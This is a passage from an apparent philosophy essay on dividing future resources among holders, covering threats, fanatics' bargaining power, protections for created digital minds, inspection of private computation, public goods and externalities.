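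Payment can also encourage the practice it is meant to stop. One of the essay's examples of a moral purchase is buying a caged bird to release it. If enough people did this, trappers would catch more birds. Similarly, if Ana pays Ben to close his casinos, other holders may open casinos hoping she will pay them too.

### Threats

Someone who takes up a practice only so that others will give them resources to stop is making a threat. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for something he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably wish that Alice had never existed. Trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off than if they had never met. But an enforcer trying to ban threats would have to know what Alice would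 have done if Bob had not cared about animals, and she has a strong reason to lie about that.

Forethought warns that even a few executed threats could destroy most of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1 per cent of all resources for harm would cancel the good that the other 99 per cent could do. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

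### Bargaining power for people who want to hurt others

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) argues that people can gain power by sincerely wishing to harm others, without making threats. He examines a version of extrapolated volition in which each person has a delegate in a parliament. The delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the final vote, so that a group with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of deciding everything. The imaginary lottery is meant to make majorities compromise with minorities.

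Suppose that 1 per cent of people are fanatics who think everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something they prefer to a 1 per cent chance of it. The others fear that chance so much that they will agree to a lesser but certain punishment, which could itself be horrific.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note on Arbital, which a comment on Cederborg's post quotes. He calculated that if the majority values a future it controls at 1 and a future the fanatics control at −*h*, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 0.01*h* to the majority. The majority should accept any deal at least as good as this.

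| Harm *h* that the fanatics would do | Value of the lottery to the majority | Most that the majority would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% of the future's value |
| 1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 101% |

A harmless group making up 1 per cent of people can ask for 1 per cent of the resources, but if the group are fanatics who would create a hell 100 times as bad as the majority's future is good, they can demand everything. In a reply to another commenter, Cederborg describes a milder version, in which Steve wants everybody else to suffer but will settle for extra galaxies, and gets more of them the more hateful he is.

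Obvious repairs cause other problems. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg (2025) notes that removing the lottery would let a united 51 per cent do whatever they liked to the other 49 per cent, even if they hardly cared about doing it. Limiting the parliament to Pareto improvements would leave it with no options, because the fanatics would consider any powerful AI that spares the heretics a change for the worse.

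His own suggestion is similar to disregarding nosy preferences, but it applies to preferences about people instead of territory. The AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless the preference expressed concern for his well-being or he approved of counting it. This would exclude the preferences of fanatics who simply want Steve to suffer, but it might not exclude those of an inquisitor who sincerely believes that punishment will save Steve's soul. The AI would therefore still need to decide what counts as concern for someone's well-being.

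Several commenters thought the danger was smaller than Cederborg claimed. One doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture for others after careful reflection, and suggested that future minds might be as capable of happiness as of suffering. If so, *h* would be about 1 and the fanatics could demand only 2 per cent. Another objected that if people's utilities have a lower limit, a terrible outcome and an even worse one may be almost equally bad, so heretics would have little reason to accept the first to avoid the second. Cederborg replied that a clever AI could always devise something much worse, and that the parliament would still give the largest bonus to whoever most wanted to hurt others. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that at least hundreds of millions of people hold fanatical views. This is more than 1 per cent of humanity, though few of them may want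 to torture everybody else.

Under division, everyone keeps their own share if negotiations fail, so the fanatics have no chance of ruling the heretics. But if the fanatics own 1 per cent of the resources, they could use their share to create victims and torture them. Suppose that outsiders care about those victims, and that each unit of resources spent on torture is 100 times as bad as a unit spent well is good. The total is then 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, the same as in the lottery, and the fanatics can demand just as much for holding back. Disregarding the outsiders' concern as nosy would take away this bargaining power, but the victims would still suffer unless a background rule protected them.

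## Who protects the minds that a holder creates or controls?

If Ben has full control of his 40 units, he can use their computing power to create people who never agreed to live there. Ana, Ben and Chandra each had a claim to some land when it was divided, but the people Ben creates would have only what he gave them. He could also decide what they know, how fast they think and what they want.

Wei Dai worries about people who would simulate enemies to punish or low-status people to rule over. Vanessa Kosoy's ban on simulating existing people without their consent would protect Ben's enemy Felix, but not a new person whom Ben creates with Felix's temperament and a different face. Kosoy accepted this gap, judging that the outcome would still be far better than extinction.

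Created people also take no part in Kosoy's bargain, because the AI can reliably identify only people who already exist and nobody else has to agree to its launch. If existing people want future people to be treated well, the bargain will reflect that. A commenter imagined that 90 per cent of existing people want to admit future people to later rounds, while 10 per cent refuse to give up any power. Kosoy replied that the 10 per cent would keep their tenth of the power forever, and that this was acceptable in return for their cooperation.

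The safety of created people would therefore depend entirely on how much existing people cared about them. If Kosoy is right that most people care little about what happens far away, few would give up much to protect the inhabitants of somebody else's utopia.

### Mind crime

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong because of what happens inside them, whatever their effects on the outside world. He mainly has in mind computations that contain conscious minds and mistreat them. Bostrom and colleagues explain why a society might tolerate this without noticing. Lawmakers have never had to consider the welfare of digital beings, and the idea may seem silly, as early laws against animal cruelty did to many people. A victim inside a processor has no face or voice. It may also be unclear what counts as mistreatment, since a digital mind could interpret a stimulus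 differently than an animal would.

Digital minds may also be cheap to create and very fast. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human brain would live through a year in about 32 seconds. If an inspector visited once a month, the mind would live through more than 80,000 years between visits.

One reply is that people can already torture animals in secret. *Digital minds must be protected from torture* answers that somebody could optimise a digital mind to suffer far more than any animal can. As evidence that people would want to do this, it cites people who describe online how they enjoy putting characters generated by language models through gore and distress. The post takes no position on whether that is wrong now. Many of those people might lose interest if they believed the characters could feel anything, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how many would torture a conscious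 being.

### Worlds full of characters who feel nothing

Yampolskiy describes the other inhabitants of a simulated universe as philosophical zombies or non-playing characters. A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but experiences nothing, and a non-playing character is one controlled by a game's software. If all of Ben's subjects were like this, he could be a tyrant without harming anyone. In 2001 Yudkowsky told members of the Extropians mailing list who wanted to simulate history that they should "use zombies".

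Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, said that programmers would then build things that looked, walked and talked as if conscious but fell outside the legal definition. Yudkowsky thought that was how it should be. But this arrangement would be safe only if the legal definition were accurate. Builders who wanted the most lifelike characters the law allowed would work as close to the boundary as possible, where a mistaken definition would do the most harm.

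Yampolskiy's universes would need very lifelike characters, because a character who was Ben's closest friend would have to remain convincing for decades. The software might have to model grief or affection in such detail that it felt them. Asking the friend would not reveal whether it was conscious, because a philosophical zombie would give the same answers as a conscious person.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that a contented digital mind could play characters who suffer, as human actors do. One such mind might play everybody in Ben's city. The danger is that the actor might build an inner model of the character, and the model might suffer while the actor feels fine. Bostrom and Shulman would forbid this, along with creating any suffering mind for entertainment. They add that some people may object even to the appearance of cruelty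 because it offends dignity. A background rule based on that objection would impose some holders' tastes on the others, since it would protect no victim.

### Testing for consciousness

Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) raises the same problem in a different context. An AI that tries to predict people accurately may build models of them so detailed that the models are people too. It might try trillions of such models and delete each one that proved wrong. To prevent this, Yudkowsky called for a test that returns 1 or 0 for any computation, and returns 0 only if the computation is not a person.

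| What the computation contains | Test returns 1 | Test returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Correct | Must never happen |
| No person | Allowed, though the AI loses a harmless model | Correct, and the AI may run it |

A test that always returned 1 would meet this definition but would rule out every character in Ben's city. A useful test would quickly clear most harmless programs. The AI could use several tests together, since a 0 from any of them would be enough to clear a program. Yudkowsky therefore thought that, in theory, nobody would need a complete explanation of consciousness, only enough understanding to be sure that certain processes lack it. He admitted that he had only trivial tests. When a commenter asked why the AI could not work one out for itself, he replied that it would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process.

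The standard is strict because there could be an enormous number of characters. Suppose 8 billion holders each have a million characters that the test has judged not conscious. If one in a billion of those characters is conscious, eight million people are living without any rights.

Research on AI systems has so far produced estimates of how likely they are to be conscious. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues start from scientific theories of consciousness and list the important features in each. One example is a "global workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. Researchers then look for these features in an AI, and the more they find, the more likely it is to be conscious.

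Theories of consciousness remain in dispute. Another study from 2025, published in *Nature*, tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory by recording the brain activity of 256 people, and the results went against important predictions of both. Bostrom and Shulman reject integrated information theory because it allows a system to have any level of consciousness regardless of how its mind functions. They expect the truth to be closer to global workspace theory, but don't think it is obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree.

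A list of indicators could warn Ben that his characters may well be conscious, but it could not work as a nonperson predicate, because a character with none of the indicators might still be conscious in a way the theories overlook. One cautious response would be to let people create advanced digital systems only when researchers can tell from a system's workings what it experiences. Until then, Ben would have to do without convincing companions or share his world with real people who had chosen to come.

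### Rights for created minds

If a holder does create conscious beings, the background rules could give them rights. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that every conscious being is a citizen from the moment it becomes conscious, so its creator may not command it, keep it inside a simulation or make it speak to them. In his view, creators may decide what kind of being to make, but having made it is only a historical fact and gives them no authority over it afterwards.

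Lee Corbin, who was also on the list, disagreed. He thought a creator could run simulated people at any speed, or shut them down, as long as the creator was never cruel. A creator who had lost interest in them could give them one second of life after a thousand years, another after two thousand more, another after three thousand more, and so on. Their lives would have no limit in theory, but their first minute would take 1.8 million years and their first hour about 6.5 billion, longer than the Earth has existed. Corbin's rule would therefore let a creator effectively end people's lives while nominally keeping them alive.

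Bradbury thought creators had every right to shut down a simulated universe when it was no longer useful and spend the resources on something else. Yudkowsky teased him that he must be a simulation himself, since his views made him one of the few celebrities who would agree to be switched off afterwards. Yudkowsky was more serious with someone who wanted to test an idea in game theory on simulated intelligences, hurting most of them and then reclaiming their matter. He asked how the man would like to learn that he was only a model in somebody's imagination and so had no rights, and told him to run the experiment at a level of abstraction too high to produce citizens.

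Corbin's main argument was that existing in a simulation is better than not existing. Even if that is true, it does not follow that creators may do as they like. A child may be glad to have been born, but its parents still have no right to starve it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that we would probably have additional obligations to beings who owe their existence to us.

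Bostrom and Shulman want something like child protection services for digital minds, since a holder could secretly create, imprison or kill them inside a computer. They also want creators to design and treat their creations so that those able to judge will probably approve of having been created. *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* describes some of their points as too human-centred, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it does not fit. This objection has force, since a right not to be deleted might matter little to a mind that runs as a thousand copies and sees each one as a brief part of its life. But such a mind could still suffer, so the objection applies to particular rights rather than to protection in general.

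Formal rights would also do little to protect someone whose creator could switch off their power. Yudkowsky's Minimum Living Space would guarantee each new citizen at least some matter to run on, whether or not it received a full share.

### Minds designed to agree

A creator might avoid most of these rights by making people who want to give them up. In 1999 the Extropians were already discussing whether it is ethical to create special-purpose minds. Two years later Bradbury proposed an extreme case, a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and came with a memory of having given informed consent. Yudkowsky called this "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". He thought there might be a woman somewhere on Earth who had decided, without coercion or false beliefs, that she wouldn't mind being copied, altered, used and destroyed to make someone else a little happier,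 and that Bradbury could then borrow a copy of her.

The woman's consent is better than Bradbury's version in that she really gave it. But she gave it for a copy that Bradbury would then alter, and the altered copy might be a different person. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that in a market where enough people wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant person could make copies of themselves until they formed an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all consented.

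Nozick raises this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in a thought experiment where people create worlds by imagining them and anyone may leave. A world's creator could imagine inhabitants who want above all to live in exactly that world, "even though in it they are abject slaves". They would never leave. No other world could attract them with a better offer, so the competition between worlds that protects everyone else would not protect them.

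Nozick forbids you to imagine a world from which it logically follows that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that they most want to live with and obey a certain person. He also forbids you to give them a history that you know will cause such wants. He allows a history whose effects you don't know, because you can't exploit them.

This last step fails for a superintelligent creator, who would know nearly everything that would follow from a design. Any mind has to want something, and the creator would know which world would suit it best. Nozick's rule, taken strictly, might forbid such a creator from making anybody. Bader suggests that the thought experiment would be simpler with random populations, which would prevent manipulation. A real creator could draw new people at random from a wide range of temperaments. But somebody would still have to choose the range, and some of the people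 would be miserable in the world they were born into.

Nozick's rule is closer than it looks to Bostrom and Shulman's advice to create minds that will approve of existing. They don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motivations, and Nozick is concerned with wants that focus on one person or one world. Under his rule, Ben could give someone a cheerful temperament that would serve her well in his city, in Ana's wilderness or almost anywhere else, but he could not make someone who would be happy only in his service. A background rule could therefore test how well a new person would do if she left.

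Philosophers have studied a similar problem among humans called adaptive preferences, which are preferences that people adjust to fit their limited options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the example of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen has argued that people who live with deprivation for a long time may learn to want very little, so their contentment is poor evidence that their lives are going well.

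One way to check for an adaptive preference is to give the person more options. If the fox had a ladder, he might discover that he liked grapes after all. This check would not identify a designed servant. Even with money, education and a home in another share, she could still choose to serve Ben, because she has no earlier or hidden preference for anything else.

Independent advice would not reveal the problem with a designed servant's consent either. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost any human into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might count only if the person has a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approves. An adviser could help someone Ben had tricked, but would find that a designed servant understood her situation perfectly and liked it.

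Some people will see nothing wrong if the servant enjoys her life, since forbidding her to serve would only frustrate her. Bostrom and colleagues allow that a human-level AI might be so unlike us that it had no interest in avoiding what we would call slavery. This argument is much weaker if she suffers, and Bostrom and Shulman would not let anybody create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created. Others will object even if she is content, because they think one person should not have such complete power over what another wants. Whichever view is right, a right to leave comes too late, because Ben has already designed her. Rules to protect people like her would have to govern what he may design.

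### Dissenters born inside a share

Suppose Ben's first citizens love his city, as he intended, but their grandchild Rosa wants to leave. Dina could at least walk out of Chandra's community, but Rosa's mind runs on Ben's computers, which also produce everything she sees. Ben could hide from her that anywhere else exists. He could slow her down by Corbin's method, or restore her from a copy he saved before she became unhappy. If he restored her every time she complained, visitors would always find her content.

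A right to leave would therefore need more support than it does in a human community. Rosa would have to learn that her world is a simulation, even if Ben and her neighbours preferred not to think about it. She would need a way to contact outsiders that Ben couldn't block, and the outsiders would need a record, which he couldn't alter, of every change to her mind. She would also need computing power elsewhere to run on.

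Moving Rosa would mean copying her to another machine. Bostrom and Shulman think such a move can count as survival. But if Ben kept an old copy of her, he could start it again after she left, and someone just like her would be back in the city, so her right to leave would have to cover her saved copies too.

### Inspecting private shares

Enforcing any of these rules requires knowing what happens inside each holder's share. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern all hardware that could house a digital mind, including private computers. Because an AI could create and abuse minds within its own mind, they think regulators may even have to monitor private thoughts.

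Yudkowsky's Sysop would have this access automatically, because it would control all matter. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) resented that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with computing material his own machines had made. Yudkowsky's standing challenge to such critics was to name one concrete thing, other than having full control of their machines, that they should be able to do but a Sysop would prevent.

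Jim Fehlinger replied that a Sysop able to out-think any conspiracy among the people it supervised was a reason to be nervous. Yudkowsky's challenge also leaves out the value of privacy. People may write, pray or experiment differently if something is watching, even if it would never stop them. Yampolskiy hopes that "what happens in your personalized universe stays in your personalized universe", and many people would want a share for that reason.

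Abuse is also harder to detect than an attack on a neighbour. The Sysop can recognise a laser by where it points, but a program that tortures someone looks like any other arithmetic until the Sysop works out what the program represents. Detecting abuse therefore requires a much deeper search.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector that could do this without exposing innocent secrets. It would be a digital mind with full access to a holder's computers. It would report whether it had found a crime, then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. But they warn that encryption may make some things easier to hide.

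The design limits what the authority learns about Ben only if the inspector's question stays the same. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from a million, so an authority that could change the question at each visit would soon know a great deal about him. The inspector might also be conscious. If so, its makers would have created a mind that agrees to lose its memories, and they would have to show that its consent was more valid than that of Bradbury's girlfriend.

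A more serious danger is that the list of crimes will grow. Bostrom and Shulman mention that laws on minimum wages, gambling, prostitution and drugs might also apply inside computers once most people live there. Ana could then have the inspectors close Ben's casinos, and the holders would again be fighting over a single moral code. Defenders of inspection can answer that the rules should cover only the treatment of conscious beings, and that without inspection any victims inside a share would be abandoned. That seems right to me, but only if a majority of holders can't later add whatever they dislike to the list.

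Holders might be allowed to choose between privacy and the power to create people. Bostrom and Shulman believe that a significant degree of consciousness requires a lot of computation, so someone who accepted hardware too limited to run a mind would not need to be inspected. Ana might accept that offer if she lived in a real forest in her own body. An uploaded person could not accept it, because any machine able to run her mind could run a victim's instead.

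## Which benefits and harms cross the boundaries between shares?

If Ana discovers how to double the yield of a crop, Ben and Chandra can use the discovery on their own 40 units without reducing her use of it. If she breeds an insect that eats the crop, it may spread to their shares. Economists call both effects externalities, meaning benefits or harms from one holder's actions to others who did not agree to them. These effects would occur even if nobody minded how their neighbours lived.

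### Research that everyone can use

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else, which economists now call non-rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which Sally can enjoy without depriving Bob. Economists call a non-rival good public if nobody can keep others from using it, as with national defence. Knowledge is always non-rival, but Ana could keep her discovery secret or sell it. Selling it would reward her for the research, but anyone who didn't pay would go without something that costs nothing to share.

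Suppose nobody can keep discoveries secret, and each unit spent on research returns 0.5 units to every holder. Ana, Ben and Chandra have 40 units each, and each decides whether to spend them all on research.

| Number who fund research | Each funder ends with | Each non-funder ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 | – |

Whatever the others do, a holder who funds research ends up with 20 fewer units than if they had not. If all the holders reason this way, nobody funds it and they each keep 40 units, although they could each have had 60.

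Samuelson's condition for the efficient amount of a public good is that the benefits of one more unit, added up over everybody, equal its cost:

*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*.

In the example, each unit of research uses 1 unit of resources and always brings 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 units of benefit, so the holders should spend everything on research. Real research usually has diminishing returns. If *g* units of research gave each holder a benefit of 4√*g*, one more unit would be worth 2/√*g* to each. A holder acting alone would stop when this fell to 1, at 4 units. The three together should continue until their combined benefit from one more unit, 6/√*g*, falls to 1, at 36 units. With *n* such holders, the efficient amount is *n*² times what they would fund separately, as long as they have enough resources.

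The efficient amount of a public good can also depend on how people divide everything else. Theodore Bergstrom's *Allocation and Distribution* (2002) gives an example in which Claude cares more about a public good than Dorothy does. If they have 100 units and keep equal amounts for themselves, they should spend 60 on the public good. By the same equations, they should spend 67 if Claude gets all the private goods and 50 if Dorothy does. So the founders of a division can't always work out the right amount of research without knowing who gets what.

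People are more generous in experiments than this reasoning predicts. In a typical experiment, students put money into a common fund, and the experimenter doubles it and divides it equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the students usually contribute 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible total. Contributions fall when they play repeatedly and rise when they can talk face to face. Ana, Ben and Chandra might therefore fund a good deal of research through conversation and a sense of fairness, but billions of strangers could not rely on that.

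### From three holders to billions

If 8 billion people each held 40 units, and each unit spent on research still returned 0.5 units to everyone, each person would end up with 160 billion units if they all contributed everything. Anyone who refused to contribute would still gain the same 20 units as before. Adding more holders therefore increases the gains from cooperation without changing how much each person gains by not contributing.

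Negotiation also becomes harder. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that require everyone's agreement, where each person alone knows how much a yes is worth to them. Under very mild conditions, and if people's valuations are independent, the chance of an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of people grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that a yes would be efficient. Ana can lower her bill by pretending that research is worth little to her, and in a large enough group, her pretence hardly affects whether the project goes ahead.

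Larger holders have less of this problem. If Chandra's community has ten members and each gains 0.5 from every unit of research, the community gains 5 per unit and would fund the research on its own. Ana and Ben would get the results without contributing. This favors community shares, as long as the community can make its members contribute.

Distance limits who benefits from a discovery. Settlers can take with them every discovery made before they leave, but later discoveries will help only those still in contact. An agreement to fund research is therefore worth most before the settlers leave.

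### Outcomes that many people value slightly

People may want something to exist even if they will never use it. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for an outcome that many people value for moral reasons, though none of them values it enough to pay for it alone. Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants together. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself. Giving away a coin is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it. But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand coins, which each noble values ten times as much as the coin he loses. All the nobles would therefore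 vote for the tax, even though none of them would give a coin on his own.

Forethought expects such goods to matter more when people own galaxies they will never visit, since most of what they can get from these galaxies is moral or ideological. In its example, a million people own one galaxy each. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't care about simulations of anyone else. Acting separately, each would fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which would make them a thousand times better off.

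In general, if people value the shared good *m* times as much as their own projects, an agreement among *n* equal holders does better than equal shares alone when

*m* × *n* > 1.

In this example, an agreement among 500 holders would make them worse off. Forethought also works through a case with 10 billion people and $100 trillion in total wealth, where people prefer their own projects even more strongly. Everyone also needs some basic goods, which matter less the more of them a person has.

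| Who owns the resources | Basic goods | Simulations of the owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Equal division doesn't help fund the shared good here unless people also agree to contribute. With other preferences, division can reduce the funding. Suppose each person needs one unit for themselves and would give the rest to the shared good. A single owner of 120 units would give 119, but 100 people who split those units equally would give only 20 in total.

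An agreement is useful only if people share some goals but not all of them. It achieves little if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on good causes regardless of how much good the money does. Forethought thinks people now behave roughly this way. Some people may prefer a smaller agreement to the largest possible one. For example, a nationalist who values the nation's benefit 100 times as much as the universal good would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. A popular cause may also be worthless or cruel, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

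Wei Dai doubted that people value the relief of distant poverty as much as Christiano's account suggests. If they did, Dai would expect governments to have tried harder to coordinate foreign aid, as they do with copyright. Dai also pointed out that small countries such as Norway and Luxembourg give a larger share of their income than large ones do, although taxpayers in a large country should gain more by acting together. Christiano replied that international coordination is generally weak, so its absence is weak evidence of what people want. But if Dai is right that much giving is meant to impress others, people may oppose an agreement that makes everyone give, because giving would no longer impress anyone.

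Forethought also considers a way to fund shared goods without enforcement, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it may contain enormous numbers of people who reason much as Ana does but whom she can never contact. Her choice is evidence about theirs. If she funds the shared good, they probably will too, but if she spends her galaxy on herself, they will probably do the same, which is worth nothing to her. She therefore can't expect to keep her own resources and still benefit from their contributions. Ana would accept this argument only if she thought that evidence about other people's choices is a reason to act even when she can't affect them. Decision theorists dispute whether it is.

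### Friends, customs and rivals

Friendship can't be part of anybody's share, because it needs a second person who is free to end it. If Ana's closest friend, Ben, moves away and loses touch, more land will not replace him. A shared culture also depends on other people. Suppose each believer who attends Chandra's festival gains 1 from the presence of every other believer, so ten believers gain 90 in total. If one of them, Dina, leaves, the total falls to 72, because she loses 9 and the other nine lose 1 each.

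If Dina leaves, the others lose her company, and that loss is an externality. If she had to compensate them for it, she would in effect be paying a fee to leave. To protect a right to leave, the background rules must treat the loss of somebody's company as a harm that requires no compensation.

Status is harder to share because only one person can come first in a contest, and dividing resources doesn't create another first place. If Ana, Ben and Chandra each spend 10 units on a monument to outdo the others, their ranking may be the same as it would have been without the monuments, and each has 10 fewer units. They would all gain from an agreement to limit the height of monuments.

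Dai doubted that isolated utopias would suit people whose lives center on such competition. Kosoy replied that the AI could add new people or that groups could share a utopia. New people would give Ana someone to compete with, but she may want the respect of her current rivals. Winning may also seem worthless to her if the AI designs the new people to lose, and if it designs real competitors instead, some of them will have to lose a competition they never chose to enter.

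Shared utopias avoid that problem because everyone in them has chosen to compete. But the people who usually win need others to lose, and those who keep losing have a good reason to leave. They might start contests that suit them better, so division could let more people do well at something, though it would disappoint anyone who wants to be admired by everybody. Dai also worried about people using AI advisers in these competitions. Their use might make separate communities more attractive to those who don't want to compete.

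### Weapons, replicators and accidents

Distance gives less protection from weapons than it seems to. If Ben, four light years away, launched a projectile at Ana at 99 per cent of the speed of light, she would see the launch only about two weeks before it arrived. A ban on weapons would not remove the danger, because an engine that can accelerate a ship to that speed can also accelerate a projectile.

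Self-copying machines could cause similar damage by mistake. If one gram of them escaped and doubled every day, it would weigh about a tonne after 20 days and more than a million tonnes after 40. Ana's neighbours would need to notice the escape early, when the damage still looked minor, and might have to enter her share to stop the machines. Waiting until the machines crossed the border would respect her control of her land but could make them impossible to stop.

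Some accidents might destroy every share. Physicists have considered whether empty space could be unstable. If it were, a disturbance in one place would start a change that spread at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Suppose that Ben's experiment would earn him 1 unit but has a probability *p* of destroying all the land. He would lose only his own 40 units, so he will go ahead if *p* is below 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Counting everyone's 120 units, he should go ahead only if *p* is below about 0.8 per cent. With 8 billion holders of 40 units each, the limit would be about three in a trillion.

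Division makes this danger worse by giving more people the chance to cause it. If each of 8 billion holders had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing such an accident every year, at least one accident would almost certainly happen within a thousand years. Having a hundred AIs run separate shares independently protects most of the land if each failure stays inside its own share, but every additional independent holder adds to the risk if any one failure destroys everything.

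### Messages that change people's minds

A message can cross a boundary without damaging anything. The communities in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* may refuse outside media and technology, such as televisions. Forethought considers the more extreme possibility of ideas so persuasive that people who merely think about them are likely to adopt them, and can't abandon them afterwards.

Compensation works badly here because the victims may no longer want it. If Ben's message converts Chandra's whole community to his way of life, its members may thank him. An outsider can call the message harmful only by judging it according to the values the members held before it arrived. But if that were always the right standard, nobody could benefit from an argument that changed their mind.

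Blocking messages is also risky. An AI that screens messages has to examine them, so the messages may influence it too. If Chandra controls everything that enters her share, she could block the message telling Dina that she may leave. A safer rule would let each adult choose a filter but let nobody block the notice about leaving. This rule would not protect people who change their filters because of a message that has already reached them.

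### Whose comet is it?

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argues that people cannot trade rights until somebody has established who holds them. He also rejects the assumption that one side is simply to blame for a harmful effect. Suppose Ana's solar collectors shade Ben's greenhouses. Allowing the collectors harms Ben, but forbidding them harms Ana. A map that marks only the edges of their land does not settle who has a right to the sunlight.

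Unclaimed resources create a different problem, because people can waste resources racing to claim them. Economists call a resource common-pool if nobody can keep others out but each person's use leaves less for the rest, as with fish in the sea. Suppose 12 unclaimed units will go to whoever reaches them first, and Ana, Ben and Chandra have equal chances. Each can expect to gain 4 units on average and might spend nearly that much on faster ships, so together they could waste nearly 12 units.

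Moving objects also make fixed borders impractical. A comet might spend a year in Ana's territory and then two centuries in Ben's. If it belongs to the owner of the territory it is in, Ana has a reason to take everything useful from it before it leaves. If it has a permanent owner, that person needs a right of passage, and someone must be liable for any damage it causes. Stars move around their galaxies, so if people owned regions of space, the stars each person owned would gradually change. Assigning the stars themselves would avoid this, but the owners would still need rules for the gas and dust between stars and for stars that pass close to each other.

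Claims can also overlap in time. Suppose Ben sends a probe at half the speed of light to a star ten light years away, a trip of 20 years. Five years later, Ana launches one at 80 per cent of the speed of light, which takes 12.5 years and arrives two and a half years before his. If the star belongs to whoever launched first, people will rush to send poor probes, and if it belongs to whoever arrives first, they will race. Registering claims in advance avoids both problems, but the register needs a rule for ordering claims made far apart. If no signal could have travelled from one claim to the other, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about which came first, and all of them can be right, so the holders would have to agree on a standard clock.

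A share may be worth less than it seems, even when its ownership is clear. Forethought points out that distant resources may already be occupied. If Ben's galaxies turn out to have inhabitants, either he bears the loss or the other holders owe him replacements. A reserve could cover such cases, but everyone else would start with slightly less.

### What the remedies need

Holders could deal with externalities by bargaining over them, taxing them, signing contracts to fund shared goods, or living farther apart.

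| Remedy | Useful for | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Coasean bargaining | Shading, noise, rights of passage | Clear rights, few parties or very cheap negotiation, and promises that people keep |
| Taxes on externalities | Pollution; taxes can also fund research | A good estimate of the harm or benefit, and someone able to collect |
| Assurance contracts | Goods that many people value | Enough signatures, and few people who hope that others will pay |
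| Physical separation | Weapons, replicators and other local hazards | Enough distance or a strong enough barrier, and little need for contact |

In Coase's example of bargaining, a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops. A herd of two destroys $3 worth of crops a year, and a herd of three destroys $6 worth. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third animal costs him an extra $3. If he does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, so keeping it still costs him $3 in lost payments. Either way, he keeps the animal only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The initial rights affect who pays but not the size of the herd.

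This assumes that making and enforcing a bargain costs nothing. Coase called that very unrealistic, because people have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation might do better when a harm such as smoke affects a large number of people.

AI may reduce these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?* considers how AI agents that search, negotiate and make deals for people could do so dramatically. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, the policy researcher Seb Krier imagines a delivery truck's AI deciding whether to pay a street's residents for its fumes or take another route. He expects thousands of people to form a bargaining coalition almost instantly if a factory wants to pollute their air. Because some residents may hold out for an absurd price, he suggests that every resident privately name a minimum and that software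 turn these into one offer at a common price.

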